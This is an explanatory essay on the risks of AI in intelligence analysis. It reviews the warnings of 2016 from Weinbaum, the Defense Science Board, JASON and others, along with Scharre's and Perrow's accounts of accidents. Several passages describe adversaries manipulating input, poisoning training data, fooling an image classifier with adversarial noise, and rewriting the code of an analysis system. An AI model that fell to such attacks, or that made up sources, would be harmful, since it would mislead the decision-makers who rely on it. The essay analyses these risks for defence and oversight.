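# Risks of AI in intelligence analysis: the warnings of 2016 and the evidence since

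## How intelligence analysis works and what AI did for it in 2016

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that decision-makers can use. A president weighing sanctions, or a general deciding where to place troops, has no time to go through intercepted calls and satellite photographs, so analysts study them and write down what they probably mean. All-source analysis combines information from every kind of source, including intercepts, imagery, human reports and public sources such as newspapers. By 2016 US agencies were giving parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), and a handful of reports and essays around that year warned of what could go wrong. The risk depends on which parts of the work the AI does and on who checks its output before a decision-maker acts on it.

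### From collection to delivery

Agencies divide the work into slightly different stages. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) reduces them to six: direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. The stages are easier to picture with an example. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (National Academies, 2019), a study of what those sciences could offer US analysts, mentions an imaginary report that North Korea is using a new port in Oceania to evade military sanctions.

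An intelligence report begins with a question from officials, such as how North Korea evades sanctions. Collectors use that priority to decide where to point a satellite and whose calls to intercept. They bring back raw material, such as hours of speech in a foreign language and thousands of pictures of docks, which linguists and software then transcribe, translate and label. The analyst starts work after this processing and sees only a fraction of the material. Analysts often filter by title or subject heading, but the National Academies point out that this fails when the heading misdescribes the contents. The analyst has to judge whether each item she reads is new, whether it contradicts other items, and whether it looks too good to be true, since an adversary may have planted it.

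Her draft then goes to colleagues whose subjects it touches, here specialists on North Korea, Oceania, sanctions, port operations and imagery. They catch mistakes she might make outside her own field, such as misreading a crane in a photograph or treating as new a report that repeats what another source sent three weeks ago. Her supervisor then looks for flawed assumptions and weak arguments, and the head of the office reads the draft too. Any of these reviewers may notice that nobody has consulted a relevant expert. A chief editor fixes sentences that readers could misunderstand, while the author checks that the edits don't change the meaning. If the report is going into the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary for the president and a few people close to him, a senior reviewer acting for the leadership of all the agencies also reads it. Senior editors pay more attention to how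 a sceptical policymaker will receive the judgement.

Analysts at all the US intelligence agencies must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. An analyst must state how good her sources are, separate what they reported from what she assumes, weigh rival explanations, and point out where a judgement has changed since earlier reports. If she writes that a freighter sat low in the water and was carrying weapons, she must make clear that the first is information and the second is a judgement. ODNI also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. A reviewer should strike out any sentence that calls an event "likely" with "high confidence", because readers could confuse the likelihood of the event with confidence in the evidence behind the judgement.

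Policymakers may receive a page in the Brief, a slide, an updated map or a phone call. Their questions then become new priorities.

Review takes time, and the National Academies note that coordination steps often drop out when an item is urgent, which can be the right choice if a commander in the field just needs a quick update. Review can also remove the right answer. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, described how this happens in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Several months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the familiar obstacles no longer ruled out German reunification. Colleagues each asked for small corrections. A senior reviewer then cut nearly all of the argument from the paper's key judgements, which made it hard to find in the final version.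 Davis thought that review improves most papers, especially bad drafts, and he conceded that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. His cases do suggest that review works well when a draft mistakenly departs from the accepted view, but badly when the accepted view is wrong.

### Warning

Warning is a judgement, given in time to act, that an attack or crisis is coming. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, distinguishes two kinds. Tactical warning identifies when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning is notice to officials that a threat has changed enough in level or character for them to rethink how ready they are.

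Warning usually cannot wait for one more report, as other analysis often can. The analyst has to build a case from fragments, conflicting reports and sometimes the absence of something that should be there. She also has to get the message across. Grabo (2002), who specialised in warning for some three decades, argues in her textbook *Anticipating Surprise* that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned. She recalls a meeting at which someone mentioned that analysts of her school had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

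Because the events are rare, most of the alarms from an automated warning system can be false even when the system is accurate. Suppose a system screens 10,000 troop movements a year, and two of them precede an attack. The base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that are of the kind sought, is then two in 10,000. If the system catches both and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless movements, which is its false alarm rate, the analyst receives two true alarms and about a hundred false ones. About 98 per cent of the alarms are wrong, although the system is right about 99 per cent of the harmless movements.

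Officials who move forces or money in response to a false alarm have less left for a real threat, and Davis observes that analysts who warn too readily get a reputation for "crying wolf". Analysts who hold back are blamed when they miss a threat. Waiting for stronger signs can reduce false alarms, but it leaves less time to act on a warning. In October 1973 CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilise and read the movements as exercises or as defence against a feared Israeli attack. They believed that Egypt would not fight before it had rebuilt its air force, a belief that the Egyptian government was deliberately encouraging. Their assessment that war was unlikely reached Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, hours after he had learned from other sources that the war had begun. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, a supervisor of the analysts explains that they decided not to panic until they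 saw one sign, then another, then a third, by which time the war was under way. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses the same war and Pearl Harbor to argue that planning around an unmistakable warning invites disaster.

### What agencies meant by AI in 2016

In 2016 "AI" mostly meant classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort items into categories. A classifier might distinguish photographs of missile launchers from photographs of lorries, or judge whether a voice matches an earlier recording. Applied to phone records, the technique is used to look for numbers whose pattern of calls resembles that of a known courier. The output is a label or a score, which the analyst can check against the original item. Blanchard and Taddeo surveyed the field several years later and still listed many tasks of this sort, including matching faces, detecting objects,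 transcribing speech so that analysts can search it by keyword, and flagging items for a person to review.

Agencies also paid for statistical models that forecast unrest. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the Open Source Indicators programme, which continuously analysed public data for early signs of riots, political crises, mass migration and disease outbreaks. Such models use past data to identify which signs tended to come before these events, then estimate the probability of new ones from current signs, but they do not explain what causes the events.

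Language models, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text, came into intelligence analysis later. They read and write prose, such as summaries and draft assessments. A classifier picks out the items an analyst should read, whereas a language model can read them for her and write a summary. A false sentence in that summary may look no different from a true one.

None of this AI could do an analyst's whole job. In 2019 the National Academies still thought that autonomous systems suitable for intelligence analysis might not exist, though they expected such systems to be developed.

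### How an analyst can rely on a machine

Once software sorts the material, the quality of the report depends partly on how the analyst treats its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Suppose a program marks every harbour photograph in which it finds a North Korean ship. If the analyst opens only the marked photographs, she will miss an important freighter that the program overlooked because it was half hidden by a crane.

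Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. An analyst who knows that a program counts well on clear days and poorly through cloud will accept its clear-day counts after a glance and recount the cloudy pictures herself. This takes more than general caution, because someone must have measured where the program fails and she must know the results.

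Two further terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", describe whether a machine needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human in the loop, it does. For example, software drafts an alert about a threat to an embassy, and the draft stays in a queue until an analyst releases it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, so the same alert goes out in five minutes unless the analyst cancels it. If she is on the phone for ten minutes, a true alert is delayed under the first arrangement, while a false one is sent under the second.

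### The case for automation

Advocates' first argument for AI was the volume of data to be analysed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that examining by hand all the imagery his agency would collect over twenty years would take eight million analysts. Blanchard and Taddeo pair this estimate with a 2017 test in which a model from the University of Missouri searched some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. The model matched human accuracy, at 90 per cent, and worked eighty times faster. Finding a known type of object in pictures is close to an ideal task for a classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would perform on harder work, but imagery analysts had been spending much of their time on such searches.

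The other half of the case concerned the analysts themselves. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA veteran Heuer (1999) applied research on human judgement to how analysts handle incomplete and ambiguous information. The biases that he and Davis described became common knowledge in the profession. Confirmation bias makes people notice what fits their view and discount what does not. Mirror imaging leads them to assume that a foreign leader will do what they themselves would consider sensible. The paradox of expertise is that the more an analyst knows about how a country normally behaves, the longer she may take to notice that its behaviour has changed. On 9 November 1989, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to come down soon when an aide came in and suggested that he turn on the television, where the Wall's opening was being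 reported.

Marlin (2018), a US Army major, argues in the monograph *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* that AI can help with both problems. She argues that analysts with too much to read can no longer tell what is important, whereas a machine processes everything quickly and without preference. Because no group has socialised the machine into a shared view, it may also reach assessments that would not occur to a person. With the machine doing the processing, analysts would have more time to work out what the patterns mean.

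The argument shows people's weaknesses more convincingly than it shows that machines would correct them. A classifier learns from cases that people chose and often labelled, and a forecasting model learns from the past. Both therefore have difficulty with unprecedented events, which is where the experts failed in 1989. Marlin also quotes John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, who said the previous wave of technology was supposed to save labour but increased the workload, because customers demanded more as analysts became more efficient.

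In December 2015, an article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, argued for letting programs that turn figures into prose write some intelligence reports. One such program had written up a small earthquake for the *Los Angeles Times*. The Associated Press news agency used another for stories on company earnings, and was publishing ten times as many as its reporters had managed, with "far fewer errors". The article pointed out that intelligence reports also follow templates. It used a declassified report on a 1980 Chinese missile test to show how a program might compare the size of new launch buildings with the old ones, match activity at a factory to the missiles made there, check whether the two had coincided before and what had followed, and draft the headline. The article acknowledged that such a program is suited to measurements from a missile test but not to a government's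 intentions, because most of the evidence about intentions is fragmentary and can't be measured.

A handful of countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, take up most of the agencies' attention. The article expected the software to free analysts from routine reports, so that they could study other countries and do more of the slow research that no template covers. To show how far automation had already gone on Wall Street, it noted that in April 2013 a false report of an attack on the White House, sent from a hacked Associated Press account, had knocked 100 points off the stock market before prices recovered.

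Reports would also go out much sooner if software handled developments such as missile tests or movements of forces "with little human involvement", because agencies would spend less time on analysis, drafting, editing and reviewing. But it is during editing and reviewing that colleagues spot misread photographs and supervisors ask what a judgement assumes.

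## What the reports and essays of 2016 warned of

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Agencies* (2016), Cortney Weinbaum asked what an agency should do with a machine's warning that leaves no time for review. Weinbaum was a former intelligence officer then working as a researcher at RAND, a non-profit research institute. Her essay, which *The National Interest* published in July 2016, is the text from that year most directly about intelligence agencies.

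No single survey from 2016 covers all the failures that people feared, so readers who want the full list have to assemble it from several texts. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, dealt with trust in machines in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, published that June. The engineering weaknesses of the newest AI are a main subject of *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON took on the study in 2016 and published its report the following January.

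### Weinbaum on the intelligence agencies

Weinbaum's main complaint is that nobody in the US intelligence agencies was responsible for the risks of the AI they built. When an agency develops a new algorithm, she writes, no one has the job of working out how it might go wrong. Even if an agency did run exercises to find out, it would have no guidelines for deciding when a system is too dangerous to build, and no official with the authority to stop it. She cites no documents or cases, so the only evidence she offers is her own account as a former insider.

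Her chief illustration comes from the stock market. A trading program places hundreds or thousands of orders to buy a share, which appear to come from many buyers. Rival programs detect the demand and raise their prices. The first program then sells its own shares at the higher price and cancels the orders, which its owners never meant to complete. All this takes less than a second, so no person can notice it, let alone decide what to do.

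To indicate how common the trick is, Weinbaum cites a figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, that only 3 to 4 per cent of stock orders go through before the trader cancels them. This is weak evidence, since honest traders also cancel orders when prices move. But her argument requires only that trading programs act faster than people can follow and that an opponent who knows their rules can steer them.

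Weinbaum asks readers to imagine similar programs watching foreign governments. They would combine intercepted calls in every language, spies' reports, and data from sensors on the ground and in space into all-source analysis. In her scenario, the computer warns of an imminent military, economic or cyber attack. The usual review would take days, or hours if the warning was truly urgent, but she argues that the program's value lies in responding before the attack.

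The agency can then review the warning as usual and risk an attack before the review is finished, or skip the review and risk acting on a mistake. The danger of delay depends on the kind of attack. An army takes days or weeks to mobilise, so a few hours of review do little harm, but a cyber attack may be over in minutes. Skipping the review is riskier when attacks are rare, because most alarms are then false.

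Weinbaum mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, only to show that autonomous systems other than weapons can be dangerous. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, took the point about speed further in a 2016 report on autonomous weapons. He warned of tight coupling, where the parts of a system are so closely linked that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

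Even if a person can intervene, an agency must still decide what to do when that person and the computer disagree. Weinbaum reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring that an operator be able to intervene at any time, although as the Defense Science Board describes it, the directive could also allow weapons that need no human intervention once someone has activated them. The intelligence agencies had no such directive. Weinbaum imagines that they adopt one, and that a computer then warns of an attack but an analyst disagrees. She asks whether the CIA would warn the president, and how much the analyst's assessment should count against the computer's.

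Weinbaum leaves both questions open. To answer them, an agency would need to know how often the program had been right in similar cases, and how often analysts had been right when they overruled it. Neither record exists for a kind of attack that has never happened. In the scenario, the analyst has checked the machine's output and rejected it, but her agency has not decided what happens next. This is a different problem from the automation bias described in later research.

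The essay illustrates the danger from adversaries with a treaty negotiation in which the United States and its allies face a hostile regime that wants nuclear weapons. Success depends on knowing which terms the regime would really give up. If AI writes the all-source analysis behind the US position, the regime can gain a great deal by manipulating the information the AI uses. Suppose the regime would accept monthly inspections, but it lets US eavesdroppers overhear several of its generals insisting on one visit a year at most. The software finds the calls consistent and reports that the regime will walk out if the Americans ask for more. The diplomats win two visits a year and think they have done well. Weinbaum expects the same danger in trade talks and peace negotiations.

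Governments planted false information long before AI. The comparison with trading is also weaker here than she suggests. A trader can test rival programs thousands of times a day and see at once how they respond, but a foreign government seldom learns how US analysts read its signals, so it would struggle to discover which lies work.

A foreign power would struggle less if it had broken into the system, as a sophisticated one does in her last scenario. It gets into the most sensitive US intelligence systems and replaces the program's code with its own. From then on, the system can't provide accurate intelligence on that country. The system's reports on every other country might look as good as ever, which would make the tampering hard to notice.

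Weinbaum ends by demanding that the agencies develop standards for assessing the risks of AI, make someone responsible for carrying out the assessments, and give someone authority to oversee the programmes. She does not ask them to stop building AI. Her demands address her opening complaint better than they address her scenarios. An assessment might reveal, before any crisis, that nobody has decided what to do when the analyst and the computer disagree, but it would not make a warning easier to check in ten minutes.

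### The Defense Science Board on trust

The power to intervene is of little use to someone who is not ready to use it. The Defense Science Board describes a problem that it says has occurred throughout the history of automation. Software handles a task until something goes wrong, and a person who has been doing other work must suddenly take control. The Board calls it well documented that people are bad at switching tasks this way and diagnosing a complicated problem that the machine was handling a moment ago, although it cites no study there. In an intelligence agency, the person might be an analyst on the loop who gets back to her desk with one minute left to cancel an alert and has to work out from scratch why the software drafted it.

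The Pentagon had asked the Board in November 2014 to identify obstacles to wider use of autonomy. The Board defines an autonomous system as one that can choose among courses of action to reach a goal, whereas an automated system follows fixed rules. Many of its examples are drones, submarines and other vehicles, but its definition also includes "autonomy at rest", which is software that plans or advises, a category that covers AI for intelligence analysis.

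The Board lists six barriers to trust between people and such systems. It illustrates them mainly with military operations and aircraft, but each has a counterpart in analysis. One is that machines do not perceive or reason as people do. A program may use different data from the analyst's and reach its conclusion in a way she never would, so she can't check it by repeating her own reasoning. Another is that machines may be unable to detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for. A classifier trained on pictures of harbours in summer may label ships in a frozen harbour with the same confidence.

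Another barrier is that people may be unable to see what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, correct or stop it in time, or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. To make that reconstruction possible, the Board wants machines to keep a comprehensible record that nobody can alter. An agency that had sent the president a false warning would need such a record to find out whether the error came from a source, a translation or the model.

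People and machines can also work towards different goals without anyone noticing. The Board says this happened in many of the airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation. The crew might be following the glide path down to the runway while the flight computer was set to abort the landing and climb. Likewise, an analyst might want the most dangerous item of the day while her software ranks items by their resemblance to ones she has opened before. Clumsy interfaces are another barrier, because pointing and clicking takes time that people in a crisis do not have.

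The remaining barrier is that some systems keep learning after delivery. As they change, the tests they passed beforehand no longer show how they behave. Even an analyst who has learned where a program fails may be relying on outdated knowledge.

The Board treats over-trust and under-trust as errors of calibration and says either will lead people to misapply a system. An analyst can pass on a program's false alarm by trusting it too much or ignore a real one by trusting it too little. The Board does not estimate how common either error is or compare the harm they do. Over-trust can also lead to under-trust, if officials who have responded to too many false alarms ignore the next one.

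To help people get the balance right, the Board suggests giving them a history of what the machine has learned and done, much as a commander can look up a soldier's rank and service record. It also recommends that people and machines rehearse missions together, and that systems be able to explain their recommendations and signal when they are near the limits of their competence. The Board wants red teams, independent groups that attack a system as an adversary would, to work on it from the first design onwards.

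The Board considers adversaries because commercial AI rarely faces an opponent who is trying to defeat it, while military AI usually will. A system that learns from experience adjusts its estimates of how likely an event is and how bad each outcome would be. The Board warns that an adversary could "mis-train" such a system by arranging misleading experiences. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a mobilisation will end in an attack from the share of past mobilisations that did. If one of ten past mobilisations ended in an attack, its estimate is 10 per cent. A hostile neighbour then mobilises forty times and sends the troops home each time. The estimate falls to one in fifty, or 2 per cent, so an alarm set to go off at 5 per cent does not go off when the real attack comes.

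The CIA analysts of 1973 also mistook a real mobilisation for an exercise, and no software was involved. A program that learns adds another danger, because the estimate falls without anyone deciding to lower it, so no reviewer can object. Researchers now call this data poisoning, which means corrupting a model by planting material in the data it learns from. The regime in Weinbaum's treaty talks uses manipulated input, which is data that an adversary has shaped so that a model misreads it. This can work even if the model never learns anything new. The intruder in her last scenario rewrites the program itself instead.

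Testing would not reliably catch these failures. The Board considers the Pentagon's methods inadequate for software that learns, because testers cannot try everything and the right answer may change as new data come in. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, including against the tricks an adversary is likely to use.

Despite these concerns, the Board's central conclusion is that the Pentagon must speed up its adoption of autonomy, because faster decisions would let US forces act before an adversary could respond, and because commercial companies were making the same technology available to everyone, including adversaries. The Board treats mistrust partly as a safety problem and partly as an obstacle to adoption, and it intends its recommendations both to build trust and to speed up progress. Quoting its six barriers as a case against military AI therefore contradicts their purpose.

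Several of the Board's proposals would have extended AI's role in intelligence. One was a tool, estimated to cost $20 million to $30 million, that would search the computers and phones that special forces seize, map the owner's contacts and help produce finished intelligence in real time. A more ambitious proposal was an early awareness system for social movements around the world, which would cost about $75 million over four years. It would take in intelligence, public data and social media "with minimal human intervention", work out what was causing events, and estimate what would happen if the United States acted. The Board called the human work that such models then required a "stifling bottleneck".

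The Board acknowledged that existing forecasting systems were poorly suited to predicting coups. The Open Source Indicators programme had given seven days' notice of civil protests, and a Pentagon system called ICEWS produced monthly forecasts for individual countries, but both relied on correlations. Finding correlations takes many past examples, and coups are too rare to provide them. To address this, the Board proposed causal models, which would need fewer examples but would require a clear understanding of what leads to a coup.

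Nobody can check a causal model against events that have not yet happened, so the Board suggested a competition. Entrants would qualify by "predicting" past events withheld from their data, and a prediction would count as correct if the real outcome was among those the system listed as likely, a rule that favours long lists. For events still unfolding, judges would give one prize for the completeness of the list and another for persuasiveness, meaning how clearly a system identified causes and how well it supported them with evidence. But a clear and well-supported explanation can still be wrong, and if officials learned to rely on the most persuasive system, the competition could produce the over-trust that the same study warns against.

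### JASON on deep learning

The Defense Science Board asks whether people can trust a machine appropriately. JASON's account of deep learning, the technique behind much of AI's progress since about 2010, suggests that even the engineers may not know how far to trust a machine. A deep neural network passes its input, such as a photograph, through many layers of simple calculations. The calculations depend on millions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these until the outputs match examples that people have labelled, so a network can learn to recognise a ship without anyone writing a rule for it.

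Engineers expect a product to be reliable, maintainable, verifiable and hard to attack. JASON calls these qualities the "ilities" and judges deep learning weak on them. The main difficulty is with a network's parameters rather than the code that runs it, which programmers know how to write and check. The parameters depend on the training data, the order in which the network processed the data and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different parameters and will probably give different answers in unusual cases. This matters a great deal for warning of attacks, because attacks are unusual cases.

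Engineers cannot solve this problem by testing either. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so mathematicians can treat it as a point in a space of three million dimensions. Training divides that space into regions, such as "panda" and "gibbon". If each number can take 256 values, as in an ordinary image file, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits, and testers can try almost none of them. JASON concludes that a network's response to all possible inputs is unknowable, and that the space will always contain pockets in which the network is wrong.

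Researchers had already shown how to find such a pocket. JASON describes a 2015 experiment by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The network's parameters can be used to calculate the direction in the space of pictures that leads most directly from "panda" to "gibbon". That direction is also a picture, which looks like random noise to people. The researchers multiplied this noise by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. The result still looked like a panda to people, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. An analyst who used the confidence score to decide which labels to check would have checked the correct label and accepted the wrong one unchecked.

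The experiment proves that such errors exist, but a spy agency's adversary would find them harder to exploit. The calculation uses the network's parameters, which the adversary would have to steal or approximate. The adversary also can't edit the pixels of a US satellite photograph, so it would have to alter the object on the ground and hope the effect survived changes in light and angle. JASON does not make these qualifications, and argues that a commercial service may be able to tolerate such mistakes but the Pentagon probably can't.

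JASON also expects trouble from more ordinary sources. Software that meets 80 per cent of a need is often good enough for a company, but many military uses require the remaining 20 per cent as well. The training data may not resemble the real world. Researchers usually report a single measure of accuracy, although some errors are much worse than others. A program that mistakes a fishing boat for a ferry and one that mistakes a missile launcher for a lorry could get the same score. Developers can add training examples to prevent the worst errors if they foresee them, but commercial experience suggests that it is very hard to foresee them all. JASON therefore wants testers to look for weaknesses beyond the conditions the designers expected, and wants systems that engineers can change quickly.

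That complicates Weinbaum's demand for someone who anticipates how an algorithm may go wrong. Even a diligent person would miss some failures, so she would need the authority to order more tests after a system was in use, and to have it changed or withdrawn.

One remedy is to put the network inside a larger hybrid system, with other parts that supervise it and that engineers can check by established methods. JASON also recommends that the Pentagon help to develop a discipline of AI engineering. It expects AI to be integral to most future defence systems and does not advise against using deep learning. The briefings it received were all unclassified, came largely from academics and did not cover the Pentagon's own development programmes, so the report can't show how well any system in military or intelligence use performed.

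The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, summarised the JASON report in January 2017 and described the difficulty of validating AI as "a major obstacle" to its adoption by the Pentagon. JASON itself called it a "potential roadblock". The summary includes the advice to keep investing in research, but a reader who remembered only the obstacle would think the report more sceptical than it is.

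Ilachinski (2017) made a similar argument that winter in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He claims that there is a fundamental trade-off between how well an AI system performs and how well people can understand how it works. He infers this from recent successes, such as the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. A few striking cases can't establish a general law, and JASON's hybrid systems, if they worked, would soften the trade-off. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hoped to soften it too, and in 2016 called for research on explainable AI, meaning methods that show a user why a model gave a particular output.

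Ilachinski argues that testing a machine alone cannot measure trust, because trust is not a property of the machine. Testers would have to watch people use the system in realistic conditions and repeat the tests as the system learned. This applies to analysts as much as to soldiers. He also worries that people will be less able to predict and control systems as they become more complicated, a danger he calls "complacency in complexity".

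### What the warnings can establish

Weinbaum's scenarios show that a failure could follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often it would happen. They also expose decisions that nobody has made, such as whose judgement should reach the president. The Defense Science Board drew on experience with aircraft and other automation, but people may treat software that reads documents differently from an autopilot. JASON's panda example shows that an error is possible, but that error occurred only in a laboratory.

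Experts also fail to foresee some developments. According to Ilachinski, most AI specialists had expected a computer to need another 15 to 20 years to beat a Go champion, but one did so in March 2016. Weinbaum foresaw machines that produce all-source analysis, but in her scenarios adversaries cause the false intelligence. She does not consider that a program might make up a source without an adversary involved.

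Agreement among the texts is weaker support than it looks, because the Board, JASON and Ilachinski all wrote for the US defence establishment within a year of one another and may have learned from the same people. A warning without a date or a rate is also hard to refute, since its author can always reply that the failure is still to come. Each one becomes testable once someone specifies what evidence would count for it and what would count against it:

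| Failure | Who raised it | Reasoning | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response outruns review | Weinbaum | Analogy with trading; scenario | People or machines act on false alarms that a check would have caught | Short reviews catch false alarms and still leave time to respond |
| A fault spreads through tightly coupled systems | Scharre | Analogy with accidents in other industries | Investigators trace an accident to links too fast for anyone to break | Automatic limits or pauses reliably contain such faults |
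| The analyst and the machine disagree, and no rule decides | Weinbaum | Scenario | Agencies improvise, or one side wins by default | Agencies follow rules based on the track records of both |
| People over-trust the machine | Defense Science Board | Engineering judgement | People accept wrong advice that they would have rejected unaided | Reliance falls when the machine is less reliable |
| People under-trust the machine | Defense Science Board | Engineering judgement | People reject correct advice and do worse as a result | People accept good advice even after seeing the machine err |
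| A person must suddenly take over | Defense Science Board | Experience with automation | Supervisors diagnose problems late or wrongly | Supervisors with other duties step in as well as those who watch throughout |
| An adversary manipulates the input | Weinbaum; JASON | Analogy and scenario; laboratory demonstration | Deception works on systems in realistic conditions | Attacks fail outside the laboratory, or analysts catch them |
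| An adversary mis-trains the system | Defense Science Board | Engineering judgement | Planted data change a model's output and pass its tests | Developers routinely find and remove planted data |
| An intruder rewrites the system | Weinbaum | Scenario | Intruders alter a working system without detection | Red teams with time and skill fail to do so |
| The system makes errors that nobody can predict or explain | JASON; Ilachinski | Mathematical argument; recent examples | Systems that pass their tests fail badly in use | Tests predict failures, or explanations help people catch them |
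| Forecasts miss rare events | Defense Science Board | Statistical argument | Models that forecast protests well miss coups | Models forecast coups better than analysts or simple base rates do |
| Nobody is responsible for foreseeing failure | Weinbaum | An insider's observation | Agencies deploy AI with no risk assessment or named official | Named officials assess systems and have stopped some |

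## Accidents and false alarms: what happens when machines outpace review

Weinbaum feared that a machine's warning could leave no time to review it. The earliest evidence comes from accidents outside the intelligence agencies, in which machines acted, or prompted people to act, faster than anyone could check them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) used several of these accidents to explain why speed makes a fault dangerous. He assumed that weapons that choose their own targets would work well most of the time, and asked what would happen when one failed.

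### The damage a fault can do

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. Damage potential is low for a faulty toaster, which burns the bread, and high for a faulty self-driving car in a crowded street, which can kill people.

A human in the loop can stop a faulty machine before its next mistake, while a human on the loop must first notice the fault and work out what is wrong. With a "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene until the task is over. Whether a person can intervene in time also depends on the speed of the task. A steering wheel gives a passenger "merely the illusion of control" if the car is moving fast through dense traffic and he isn't paying attention.

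Scharre illustrates the effect of time by imagining the same fault in several weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the pilot has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, searches a wide area by itself for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one wrong target, but the Harpy has far more opportunity to find one. A drone that carried several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If it needed approval for each shot, its controller could stop it after the first mistake.

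Using many copies of a system makes the problem worse, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Thousands of identical weapons might make the same mistake at the same time, which is extremely unlikely with thousands of soldiers because people are more varied.

Analysts can also make the same mistake as each other, because they share training and read the same reports. In 1973 a whole group of them misread the Egyptian mobilisation. Still, one analyst can disagree with another, while a second copy of a program usually repeats the first copy's error.

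The model also applies to written work. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that software writes 200 summaries of foreign documents a day and that a fault makes 5 per cent of them wrong. Perhaps it sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates from Persian. That produces ten wrong summaries a day, so if someone finds the fault after ten days, 100 are in circulation. The total is the daily output, times the share that is wrong, times the number of days:

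| Time until someone finds the fault | Wrong summaries in circulation |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 |
| 3 days | 30 |
| 10 days | 100 |
| 30 days | 300 |

An analyst could bring the number of wrong summaries close to zero by checking each one against the original before releasing it, but she would be reading 200 documents a day again. Spot checks take less time. If she checks ten summaries a day, picked at random, she has about a 40 per cent chance each day of coming across a wrong one. On average she would come across the first after two or three days, when about 25 wrong summaries are already in circulation. This assumes that she recognises the error and realises that it is part of a pattern. If five agencies each run a copy at the same volume, there are five times as many wrong summaries.

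The number of wrong summaries measures only how far a software fault has spread. A hundred wrong summaries about wheat harvests may do less harm than one about a planned attack. Stopping the software doesn't end the harm, because analysts may already have used the summaries in their own reports, which someone must also trace and correct.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His theory of "normal accidents" describes systems that are both tightly coupled, so faults spread fast, and complex, so their parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee.

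His best-known example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but was still hot, and a second valve opened to release the pressure. That valve stuck open, and its warning light failed.

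All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Meanwhile, they guessed at the cause from a control room with some 2,000 alarms, and some of their corrections were wrong.

An intelligence agency could build something similar out of software. One program translates an intercepted call, another picks out the names, a third scores the threat and a fourth alerts an embassy. A mistranslation could reach the embassy within seconds, even if the other programs worked correctly. An analyst who reads the translation before the third program scores the threat loosens the coupling. Scharre compares a person in this position to a circuit breaker.

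A "normal" accident need not be frequent. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters will still occur about a hundred times in a million. The rate is hard to know beforehand. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. An official assessing the risks of intelligence software, as Weinbaum wanted, could face the same disagreement.

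Like the warnings of 2016, Perrow's claim is hard to refute because it has no date. It is easier to test whether careful organisations have fewer accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme for submarine design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre accepts that record but doubts that most armed forces could match it, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

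Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, has more confidence in safety reviews. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, he describes the reviews that a weapon must pass before engineers develop it fully, but he concedes that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a complex system will perform against an enemy that adapts. A Pentagon report he quotes uses "tightly coupled" for a machine that works closely with a person. In Perrow's sense of the term, adding that person may make the system less tightly coupled.

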